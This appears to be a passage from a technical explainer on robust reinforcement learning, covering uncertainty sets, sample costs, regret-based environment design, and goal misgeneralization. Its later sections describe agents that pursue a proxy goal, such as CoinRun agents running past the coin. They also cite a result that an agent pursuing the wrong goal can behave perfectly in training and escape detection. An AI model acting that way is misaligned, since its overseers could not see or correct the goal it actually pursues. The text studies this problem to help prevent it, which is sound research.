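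The procedure always converges, for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. Suppose two sets of state values differ by at most 1 in every state. Then their averages under any single distribution also differ by at most 1, and so do their lowest averages over U(s, a). Discounting shrinks this difference to at most γ. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to cut the error by a factor of ten.

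Only the search in step 2 adds work to ordinary planning. For several useful kinds of set, this search is over a single number, however many next states there are. Iyengar found that robust planning with such sets takes only modestly longer than ordinary planning, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness adds "practically no extra computing cost".

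### Three ways to measure distance from the nominal model

A common way to define U(s, a) is to include every distribution p whose distance from the nominal distribution p⁰ is at most some radius. Three measures are especially common:

total variation: ½ Σ |p(s′) − p⁰(s′)|

chi-squared: Σ (p(s′) − p⁰(s′))² / p⁰(s′)

Kullback-Leibler: Σ p(s′) log(p(s′) / p⁰(s′))

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures depend on relative changes, so raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.11 uses up much more of the radius than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

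An agent chooses between two actions with the same immediate reward and no discounting. Under the nominal model, the risky action leads to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its nominal value is 6 + 1.2 + 0 = 7.2. The safe action always leads to a state worth 6. An ordinary planner therefore takes the risky action.

Suppose the designer uses a total variation radius of 0.2. The adversary does the most damage by moving 0.2 of probability from the best next state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the risky action's value falls to 4 + 1.2 + 0 = 5.2.

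The value of the safe action depends on which next states the set allows. If it allows only those with positive probability under the nominal model (the model's support), the safe action has one possible outcome and keeps its value of 6, so the planner chooses it. If probability may move to any state, the adversary sends the agent to the state worth 0 with probability 0.2. The safe action is then worth only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and the planner goes back to the risky action.

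For chi-squared sets, *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that is simple as long as no probability reaches zero. The worst-case value is then the nominal average minus the standard deviation times the square root of the radius. The risky action has a nominal average of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so a radius of 0.25 gives 7.2 − 0.5 × 3.6 = 5.4. For Kullback-Leibler sets, the worst distribution comes from multiplying each nominal probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the value of the state, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1.

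| Uncertainty set | Radius | Worst probabilities of 10, 4 and 0 | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Total variation, any next state | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Total variation, nominal support only | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.20 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.1 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 | 5.5 | 6 |

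The radii are on different scales, so the table doesn't rank the sets by caution. It does show that the chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler sets don't change the safe action's value. In both formulas, the distance is infinite if p gives any probability to a next state whose nominal probability is zero, so no finite radius allows such a state. At a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 2.3, the adversary can make the risky action lead to the worst state every time, which reduces that action's value to 0, while the safe action is still worth 6.

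A Kullback-Leibler set of this kind can make known dangers more likely, but it can't introduce a next state that has zero probability in the nominal model. This matters most when the nominal model is estimated from data. Iyengar gives a formula for the radius at which the set contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. With three possible next states and 95% confidence, the radius of 0.1 in the table corresponds to about 30 observations of the risky action. Suppose there is also a hole in the floor, and the agent falls into it 2% of the time. The chance that 30 observations include no fall is 0.98³⁰, about 55%. If they include none, the estimated probability of a fall is zero, and so is its probability in every model in the set. Iyengar's formula is a large-sample approximation, so the 95% confidence level doesn't apply in this case.

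Two changes can let unseen states back in. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets that swap p and p⁰ in the Kullback-Leibler formula, so that a next state with a nominal probability of zero adds nothing to the distance and the adversary can give it some probability. With a radius of about 0.223, this reversed set lowers the safe action's value to 4.8, the same as the unrestricted total variation set. The other change is to use total variation and allow any next state, but this can be too cautious. In a maze, it would let the adversary move the mouse from one end to the other in a single step, which is physically impossible. A designer who knows which transitions are possible can list them and restrict the set to those, but the result then depends on the list.

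### Why the set has to be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation works only if the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each state and action separately, without restricting its choices for the others. Researchers call a set of dynamics that allows this (s,a)-rectangular. It is the product of the sets U(s, a), just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

To see why this helps, let p be the distribution for the present step and P′ the model for all later steps. For a fixed policy, the adversary wants to minimize the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

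min over p and P′ of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′; P′)]

= R(s, a) + γ min over p of Σ p(s′) [min over P′ of V(s′; P′)]

The second line is valid because choosing p does not restrict the choice of P′, and a single P′ can be the worst for every next state. The planner can therefore give each state a single worst-case value and work backward.

Without rectangularity, this separation fails. Suppose a mouse has to pass through two corridors while a steady wind blows either east or west. In an east wind, the mouse has a 50% chance of getting through the first corridor and always gets through the second. In a west wind, these chances are reversed. Either way, the mouse has a 50% chance of getting through both corridors. A rectangular set also includes a model with an east wind in the first corridor and a west wind in the second, so the worst-case chance falls to 25%. To get the correct answer of 50%,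 a planner would have to keep track of which wind it had assumed in the first corridor when it evaluated the second, so one value per state would no longer be enough.

This extra caution is common in practice, because many causes act in several states at once. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) give the example of a model of a patient's health, where the states are stages of health and the actions are treatments. A patient's genes may influence the course of the disease at every stage, so errors in the estimated transitions should be related across stages. A rectangular set allows the worst error at every stage, even if no single patient could have all of them together.

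A designer can reduce the caution somewhat by using s-rectangular sets. These let the adversary choose separately for each state, but link the probabilities for different actions in the same state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) illustrates the difference with a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, even though customers usually don't know how much the shop has ordered. An s-rectangular set can require demand to follow the same distribution whatever the order.

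It also changes the kind of policy that is best. Suppose a mouse has to choose between two doors, with a cat behind one of them. In the (s,a)-rectangular version, the adversary can in effect put the cat behind whichever door the mouse picks, so the mouse always loses. In the s-rectangular version, the adversary has to place the cat before the mouse picks. A mouse that always goes left still loses in the worst case, but one that chooses at random escapes half the time. For (s,a)-rectangular sets there is always a best policy that doesn't randomize. For s-rectangular sets there may not be, so the robust Bellman equation has to search over probabilities φ(a) for the actions:

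V(s) = max over φ of min over P in U(s) of Σ φ(a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Searching for the worst dynamics in a set makes planning harder, but *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that it is often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

An s-rectangular set can be more cautious than an (s,a)-rectangular one. In the version that Li, Wang and Si analyze, all actions in a state share a budget equal to the number of actions times a radius ρ. The adversary can divide this budget equally among the actions or use it all on one. The set therefore contains the (s,a)-rectangular set that gives each action a radius of ρ, which makes it more cautious at the same ρ. To benefit from the link between actions, the designer has to choose a smaller budget or build the link into the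 set directly, as with the demand distribution.

Sets without any rectangular structure describe many problems better, but computing the best robust policy for them is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every such problem in a reasonable time as problems grow. This matters because the sets that make the best use of limited data often aren't rectangular, according to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023).

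Goyal and Grand-Clément propose a compromise in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. In two test problems, their policies did better than those from s-rectangular sets, in the worst case and in the nominal model. However, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) showed that only s-rectangular sets are tractable in full generality. Other structures need an additional assumption, such as rewards that don't depend on the next state.

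### What robust planning gives up by not learning

Rectangularity can also give the adversary too much freedom over time. Iyengar notes that it lets the adversary choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to the same state and takes the same action. Iyengar proved that if the policy is stationary, meaning that it always responds to a given state in the same way, an adversary who must choose once and stick to it can do just as much damage. But a policy with memory might learn which model it is in, as the mouse at the two levers did.

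Suppose the uncertainty set in that example contains only two models, one in which the left lever works and one in which the right lever works. If the adversary can switch between them before every press, the mouse's best strategy is to press at random, which earns an expected 50 pellets from 100 presses. This is the answer the robust Bellman equation gives. If the same lever works throughout, a mouse with memory can be sure of at least 99 pellets.

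Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the robust Bellman equation is correct for different kinds of agent and adversary, and linked its failures to the agent's ability to learn about the adversary. The equation can fail when an agent with memory faces a fixed model from a set like the one with two levers. It is correct if the set also contains all mixtures of the two models, because the adversary can then choose one in which each lever works half the time. In that model, the mouse has nothing to learn and gets 50 pellets on average whatever it does. The equation is also correct for every (s,a)-rectangular set, which in the lever problem would include a model in which neither lever works.

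Robust planning may therefore be a poor choice when the real environment is unknown but fixed and the agent can safely test it. It is more attractive if the agent might not recover from its first mistake, or if conditions can change from one step to the next.

### What robustness costs in samples

When the nominal model has to be estimated from samples, learning a robust policy might take more data than learning an ordinary one. Most theory on this question assumes a simulator that can generate a random next state for any state and action, as many times as the learner requests. The learner samples N next states for each state-action pair, uses their frequencies as the nominal model, builds the uncertainty set around that model, and runs robust value iteration. With S states and A actions, this takes N × S × A samples.

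The aim is a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The table gives the number of samples needed, omitting constants and logarithms. Here σ is the radius, p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, and t is a mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which an agent's starting state no longer matters.

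| Problem | Uncertainty set | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning, discounted | None | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Robust, discounted, (s,a)-rectangular | Total variation | SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{1/(1 − γ), 1/σ} |
| Robust, discounted, (s,a)-rectangular | Chi-squared | SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Robust, discounted, s-rectangular | Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared and similar | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ p_min ε²) |
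| Robust, average reward, (s,a)-rectangular | Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared and similar, small radius | SA t² / (p_min ε²) |

Shi and colleagues proved the two (s,a)-rectangular results for discounted rewards. With total variation sets, robust planning never needs more samples than ordinary planning, apart from constants and logarithms, and it can need fewer. For γ = 0.9, the part of the sample requirement that depends on γ and the radius σ is a factor of 1,000 for ordinary planning. For robust planning, the factor is also 1,000 when σ is at most 0.1, but it falls to 200 when σ is 0.5. They also proved that no method can do substantially better.

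The saving arises because an adversary with a large total variation radius can send the agent to the worst state with substantial probability at every step. This limits how far ahead planning is useful, so errors in the model build up over fewer steps. The result concerns how easily a learner can find the best worst-case policy for a given set. It doesn't imply that this policy is good, and a radius of 0.5 could make it extremely conservative.

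For chi-squared sets with a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues proved that robust planning needs more samples than ordinary planning by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rare events help explain the difference. A chi-squared adversary with a radius of 1 can raise an event's probability from a nominal 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The event then matters a good deal to the worst case, but the learner may need around 10,000 samples to see it once. Under total variation, the adversary can move the same amount of probability whether or not the learner has seen the event.

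For s-rectangular sets, Li, Wang and Si proved a bound that grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, whereas the best earlier bound grew with the square of that number. For 100 states and 10 actions, this part of the bound falls from a million to a thousand. Their result holds for every radius, and they conclude that s-rectangular sets are statistically no harder to learn with than (s,a)-rectangular ones. The rate in their abstract leaves out p_min, the probability of the rarest transition. If p_min is 1 in 1,000, the full bound is a thousand times larger than that rate.

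The constants are large as well. Li and colleagues give an explicit bound on the learned policy's shortfall after n samples per pair:

18 / ((1 − γ)² √(n p_min)) × √log(4S²A / η)

where η is the probability that the bound fails. Take a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.01 and η = 0.05. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1, when returns can range from 0 to 10, the formula requires more than 3 billion samples for each pair. Actual learning is probably much faster, since the bound has to cover the hardest problems. The formula is more useful for judging how the requirement grows than for deciding how much data to collect. In a simulated inventory problem, the measured error fell roughly with the square root of the number of samples, as the theory predicts.

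*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gave the first such guarantee for long-run average reward, which suits systems that run indefinitely, such as a warehouse. It presents two methods. The first turns the problem into a discounted one with γ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per state-action pair, so γ approaches 1 as data accumulate. With 10,000 samples per pair, γ is 0.99. The second adds a small probability of jumping to a fixed state at every step, which keeps the estimated system stable. Neither method requires knowing the mixing time in advance.

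Their guarantee requires that the effect of the starting state on the nominal system fades over time under every policy. It also requires a very small radius, and a two-state example shows why. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and switches between them with probability 0.01 per step whatever it does. Its long-run average is 0.5 per step. With a Kullback-Leibler radius of just over 0.01, the adversary can remove the switch out of the bad state, which traps the agent there and reduces its long-run average to 0. The theorem allows a radius of at most 0.00125 for this example, and the radius of 0.1 in the earlier table is 80 times that limit. The guarantee therefore covers small errors in the model, but not the larger differences that often separate a simulator from reality.

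All these results depend on being able to start the simulator in any state. If a maze has a hole that opens after ten bites, the learner can start the mouse after nine bites and observe what happens next. An agent that learns a robust policy from its own experience has to reach that point first, which is a harder problem. Shi and colleagues also consider learning from a fixed set of past data. Their rates still hold if the number of state-action pairs is replaced by one divided by the rarest pair's share of the data. If a pair never appears in the data, its share is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

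The rates also assume that the planner can store a separate value for each state and action. In a maze with 100 cells, the mouse and the cheese can be in 10,000 combinations of positions, so with four actions the planner needs a table of 40,000 values. That is manageable, but a robot that sees the maze through a camera has far too many possible states for such a table.

### The reward stays outside the set

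In the standard formulation, the adversary can change where an action leads but not the reward function. Shi and colleagues use the same reward function as in ordinary planning and set aside uncertainty about it because they regard the transitions as the main difficulty. Other methods define uncertainty sets over reward functions to provide a different kind of protection.

If the reward is wrong, robust planning makes the agent pursue the wrong reward more reliably. If a designer wants a mouse to find cheese but rewards it for entering the corner, a robust planner will find a route to the corner that works even on the most slippery floor in the set. Its worst-case guarantee then applies to reaching the corner, whether or not there is cheese there.

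With a correct reward, an exact planner can't misgeneralize the way a trained network can. It receives the reward for every state and action and computes what to do in each state, including states where the cheese is far from the corner. The problem can return when a neural network replaces the table and learns from a limited range of mazes. If all those mazes have the cheese in the corner, training on the worst possible floors can still produce a mouse that goes to the corner, because no change to the floor separates the cheese from the corner.

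## Training on the environments with the highest regret

Planning for the worst case works badly if no policy can do well in some of the possible environments. Suppose an adversary designs the mazes in which a mouse trains. In one, solid walls surround the cheese, so no mouse can get a return above 0. In another, the cheese is in the right arm of the small T-maze, where the best return is 0.81, but the mouse usually turns left and averages 0.1.

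| Level | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the right arm | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the level with the solid walls. The mouse learns nothing there, because everything it does earns 0. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the T-maze, where the mouse can still improve. A level that the mouse has mastered also has a regret of 0, so this adversary avoids levels that are too easy as well as those that are impossible. The corresponding objective for the policy is minimax regret:

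min over π of [max over θ of G(π, θ)]

Minimizing the worst regret can also favor a different policy than maximizing the worst return. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy gets 0 in both of two levels, while another gets 100 in the first level and −1 in the second. The first policy has the better worst return, 0 instead of −1. But its regret in the first level is 100, while the second policy's regret is at most 1, so this objective favors the second policy.

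Minimax regret can also rule out the occasional failures that domain randomization accepts. In another of their examples, a cautious policy gets 75 in each of five levels. Five riskier policies each get 100 in four levels and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different level. Domain randomization prefers the risky policies because their average is higher, at 80, while minimax regret prefers the cautious one because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

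Dennis and colleagues prove a result for tasks where the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. If some policy succeeds in every solvable level, minimax regret selects a policy that also succeeds in all of them. This is because a policy that succeeds in every solvable level always has a regret below the gap, whereas failing in a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap.

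This condition is hard to meet. In their own maze experiments, the reward falls from nearly 1 for a quick solution to 0.1 for one on the last permitted step, and failure earns 0. Rewards for success therefore vary by about 0.9, but the lowest is only 0.1 above the reward for failure, so the theorem doesn't apply. If even the best route through a long maze earned only 0.2, a policy that gave up in that maze would have a regret of 0.2.

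### A teacher that chooses the levels

Dennis and colleagues use the term unsupervised environment design for choosing training levels automatically to suit the current policy. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open. A teacher picks levels, the policy trains on them, and the teacher then picks again. Three familiar methods differ only in the score that the teacher maximizes:

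domain randomization: a constant

worst-case return: −V(π, θ)

minimax regret: G(π, θ)

When the score is constant, no level scores higher than another, so the teacher draws levels at random. The framework covers almost any sensible way of ranking policies. Its main requirement is that if one policy's worst return is higher than another's best, the second never ranks above the first.

With regret as the score, the teacher and the policy play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The theory concerns the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The policy at that equilibrium has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

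### PAIRED

To calculate regret, the teacher needs to know the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent in their algorithm PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is the second agent, and an adversary builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

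1. The adversary builds a level, for example by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a grid.
2. Both agents play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The protagonist learns to reduce this difference, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to increase it.

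If a level is impossible, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward. Agents get more reward for solving a level quickly, so the adversary scores highest with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels. In a human-designed labyrinth, protagonists trained this way reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained on worst-case return and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization.

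At equilibrium, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret, but only if the antagonist and the adversary together respond to it as well as they can. Suppose the adversary always puts the goal behind solid walls and both agents stand still. This is an equilibrium, because none of the three can improve its score by changing only its own behavior, but the protagonist is useless. Without assuming the best joint response, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is true here because both always get 0.

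In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested PAIRED on a car-racing game. The adversary found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove worse than one trained with domain randomization. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED competitive with later methods by rewarding more varied behavior and having the agents imitate each other.

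### Robust prioritized level replay

Instead of learning to build levels, a teacher can draw them at random and keep the useful ones. Prioritized level replay does this with a buffer, a stored list of levels with high scores. Jiang and colleagues developed a robust version:

1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. To try a new level, draw one at random and run the policy in it without training. Estimate the regret and store the level if its estimate is among the highest so far.
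3. To replay, draw a level from the buffer, train the policy on it and update its regret estimate.

Step 3 samples levels with high estimated regret more often. According to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), it also gives some weight to levels whose estimates are old, because the policy may have changed since those estimates were made.

The original method also trained on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. If a share 1 − p of training uses random levels and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to

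2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, the bound allows an excess of 1, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels removes the excess. In the car-racing game, the robust version did better than the original on 20 tracks modeled on Formula One circuits, although it used half as many training updates.

### ACCEL

Random draws are less useful when the space of levels is large, because interesting levels become rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds two steps after each replay:

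4. Make a few random edits to the replayed level, such as adding or removing wall blocks.
5. Run the policy in the edited level without training, and store the level if its estimated regret is high enough.

ACCEL is based on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret, so small edits to a useful level should often produce another. In the maze experiments, it starts with empty rooms, which become more complex over many edits. When tested in mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than those in training, ACCEL agents solved 53%, compared with 25% for robust prioritized level replay. On extremely difficult terrain for a two-legged walker, the success rates were 12% and 1%, respectively.

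ACCEL has the same guarantee of minimax regret at equilibrium. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses regret, but its method moves through a graph that shows which environments are prerequisites for others.

### Why training may never reach equilibrium

None of these guarantees implies that training will reach an equilibrium. The teacher's choices affect what the policy learns, and the policy's behavior affects what the teacher chooses next. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that each policy update changes how often the policy visits each state, even if the distribution of levels stays fixed. Training therefore involves both exogenous and policy-induced shift.

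*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAIRED is unlikely to converge. The policy and the teacher that builds levels are both neural networks, so each one's optimization problem has many local optima. In the paper's method, NCC, the teacher instead assigns a probability to each level in a fixed, finite set and gets a bonus for spreading the probability out. This gives the teacher's problem a single optimum. The teacher also learns much faster than the policy so that it can keep up with the policy's changes.

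Monette and colleagues prove that NCC finds a policy at which the slope of the objective is close to zero. This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but such a policy may be only locally optimal, meaning that small adjustments don't improve it even though its worst-case regret can be much higher than the best policy's. The version they tested departs from the theory, for example by replacing low-scoring levels with new ones in most experiments. It still did much better than the other methods in the hardest solvable mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly.

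Like domain randomization and robust planning, these methods depend on the designer's set of levels. Jiang and colleagues warn that the resulting policies may not be robust if that set doesn't match real use well enough.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

The most direct way to estimate regret is to train a new policy to its best performance in each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an earlier method, FARR, does this but requires a lot of computation. Replay methods usually estimate regret from the agent's value function, its learned prediction of future return. One common score, positive value loss, measures how far results exceed the predictions and ignores cases where they fall short. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has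 achieved in that level. This second score can't show that a level is solvable if the agent has never solved it.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked both scores on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate and did not single out the levels that the agent solved only sometimes. Positive value loss singled them out weakly, but often gave high scores to mastered levels too. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts returns poorly because it sees little of its surroundings.

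The problem lies more in the estimates of regret than in regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by failure rate, which comes close to exact regret when every level is solvable. Training worked very well when they drew only solvable levels but badly when they allowed unsolvable ones, because a failure rate of 100% doesn't show whether success was possible.

They propose a different score, learnability, which is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. It is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. In four environments, training on levels with high learnability produced more robust agents than replay methods did. However, learnability does not estimate regret. A solvable level that the agent always fails has very high regret but zero learnability, including when the agent fails because it pursues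 a proxy goal.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, estimate regret from the opportunities an agent misses. Suppose a mouse can expect a return of 0.3 from the start of a maze. It happens to reach a cell from which its expected return, discounted back to the start, is 0.7, but then wanders off. If the maze is deterministic, some policy can reach that cell and get at least 0.7, so the mouse's regret is at least 0.4. This bound holds only if the values are accurate, and a learned value function may be too optimistic. The method therefore scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, which again excludes some solvable levels.

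Mead and colleagues tested their score in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to find a key. Few random mazes require the key. Prioritized level replay did very poorly with the older scores but much better with the new one. Learnability also did poorly. In larger mazes, even the new score wasn't enough, because random draws seldom produced useful levels. A learned generator that builds each part of the maze as it comes into the agent's view did considerably better, but training took about four times as long.

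Recent work applies similar estimates to language models. *SPADE* (2026) measures how much better a model does in an environment when it gets a hint. *Frontier Learning* (2026) gives a model several attempts at a reasoning problem. If at least one succeeds, the estimated regret is 1 minus the success rate, and otherwise it is 0. With eight attempts, the highest possible estimate is 0.875, when exactly one succeeds. A problem just beyond the model's ability therefore gets the same estimate as an impossible one, 0.

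### When regret can't fall any further

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to which levels to train on if the agent can't tell some of them apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, but the agent can't see which maze it is in. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong arm −1. The best return in each maze is 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its average regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term "irreducible regret" for the part of average regret that no single policy can remove, which in this example is all of it.

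Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent can see enough to find its way and the best return is at most 0.9. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so the teacher always chooses the T-mazes. The agent keeps guessing and never learns to solve an ordinary maze, even though it has achieved minimax regret. Doubling the rewards in the ordinary mazes would only delay the problem, because the teacher would use those mazes until their regret fell below 1 and then switch permanently to the T-mazes.

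Beukman and colleagues solve this by refining the objective. They first find a minimax regret policy and fix its behavior in every situation that can arise in the levels the teacher has used. They then minimize the worst regret over the remaining levels, changing the policy only in other situations, and repeat until they have covered every level. Each round leaves the regret in earlier levels unchanged, and it can't increase the worst regret in the rest because keeping the old policy is always an option.

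They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent is shown which lever is correct. In others it has to guess, and the reward or penalty is ten times as large. Robust prioritized level replay with exact regret trained almost entirely on the guessing levels, and its agent failed even when it was shown the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent guessed just as well and always chose the correct lever when shown it.

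ReMiDi requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, and its guarantee also holds only at equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stalled training has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because practical methods estimate regret so imperfectly. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common. Choosing levels by learnability doesn't avoid the problem either, because an agent that guesses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives those mazes the highest possible score.

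## How often training must tell the intended goal from the proxy

An agent that pursues a proxy goal loses reward only in distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal can require different behavior. Its regret is high in those levels, so a teacher that selects for high regret should find them. Domain randomization samples them only as often as they occur in the designer's distribution. If a few of them are enough to correct the agent, the designer can rely on wide randomization; otherwise, the training method has to search for them.

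### Moving the coin

A designer can randomize a great deal and still miss the feature that matters, as happened in CoinRun, the video game in which agents ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. After training, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through it, past the spot where the coin had always been.

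They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they placed the coin at random only within the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could still collect coins anywhere in a level.

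A maze task needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, and used a larger region in each successive training run. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

### When training leaves the goal open

If no training level distinguishes the two goals, the reward can't correct the agent, however long training lasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training level, but in some other level every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. A capable agent that pursues the second goal everywhere will then behave perfectly throughout training, so a method that evaluates agents only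 by their training reward provides no reason to reject it.

Which goal an agent learns then depends on the network's design and on luck. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied the role of luck by training over 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and which mazes are selected. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another color.

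When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When it was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups moved through the maze as efficiently as before. The researchers trace much of the difference to how computers encode color. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either one, and nothing in training favored one over the other. Only an agent that uses the green channel also responds to a green line.

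In another experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who tests a handful of agents will probably not see one like it, and a test of one agent is weak evidence about another, even if both were trained the same way.

The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents to fetch one object and then a different one. The agents stayed somewhat attracted to the first object's features, even when the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. A mouse that has spent most of its training running to the corner might therefore need more distinguishing levels than one that saw them from the start. The experiments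 don't test this directly, because the reward changed between the stages.

### A definition of distinguishing levels

To study mathematically how often training must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two types of level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible.

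These definitions fit the earlier example of the mouse, the cheese and the corner, but they also cover less obvious levels. If the cheese is within reach but walls seal off the corner, every policy gets 0 on the proxy goal, so a policy that avoids the cheese is as good as any other by that standard. This level therefore counts as distinguishing too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues speak of "possibly" distinguishing levels because a mouse that wants the corner might still happen to eat the cheese.

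A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is an exogenous shift in which distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### How a small average loss can hide the wrong goal

In practice, training stops at a policy that is good enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC.

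The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, because pursuing the proxy goal optimally is also optimal for the intended one. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

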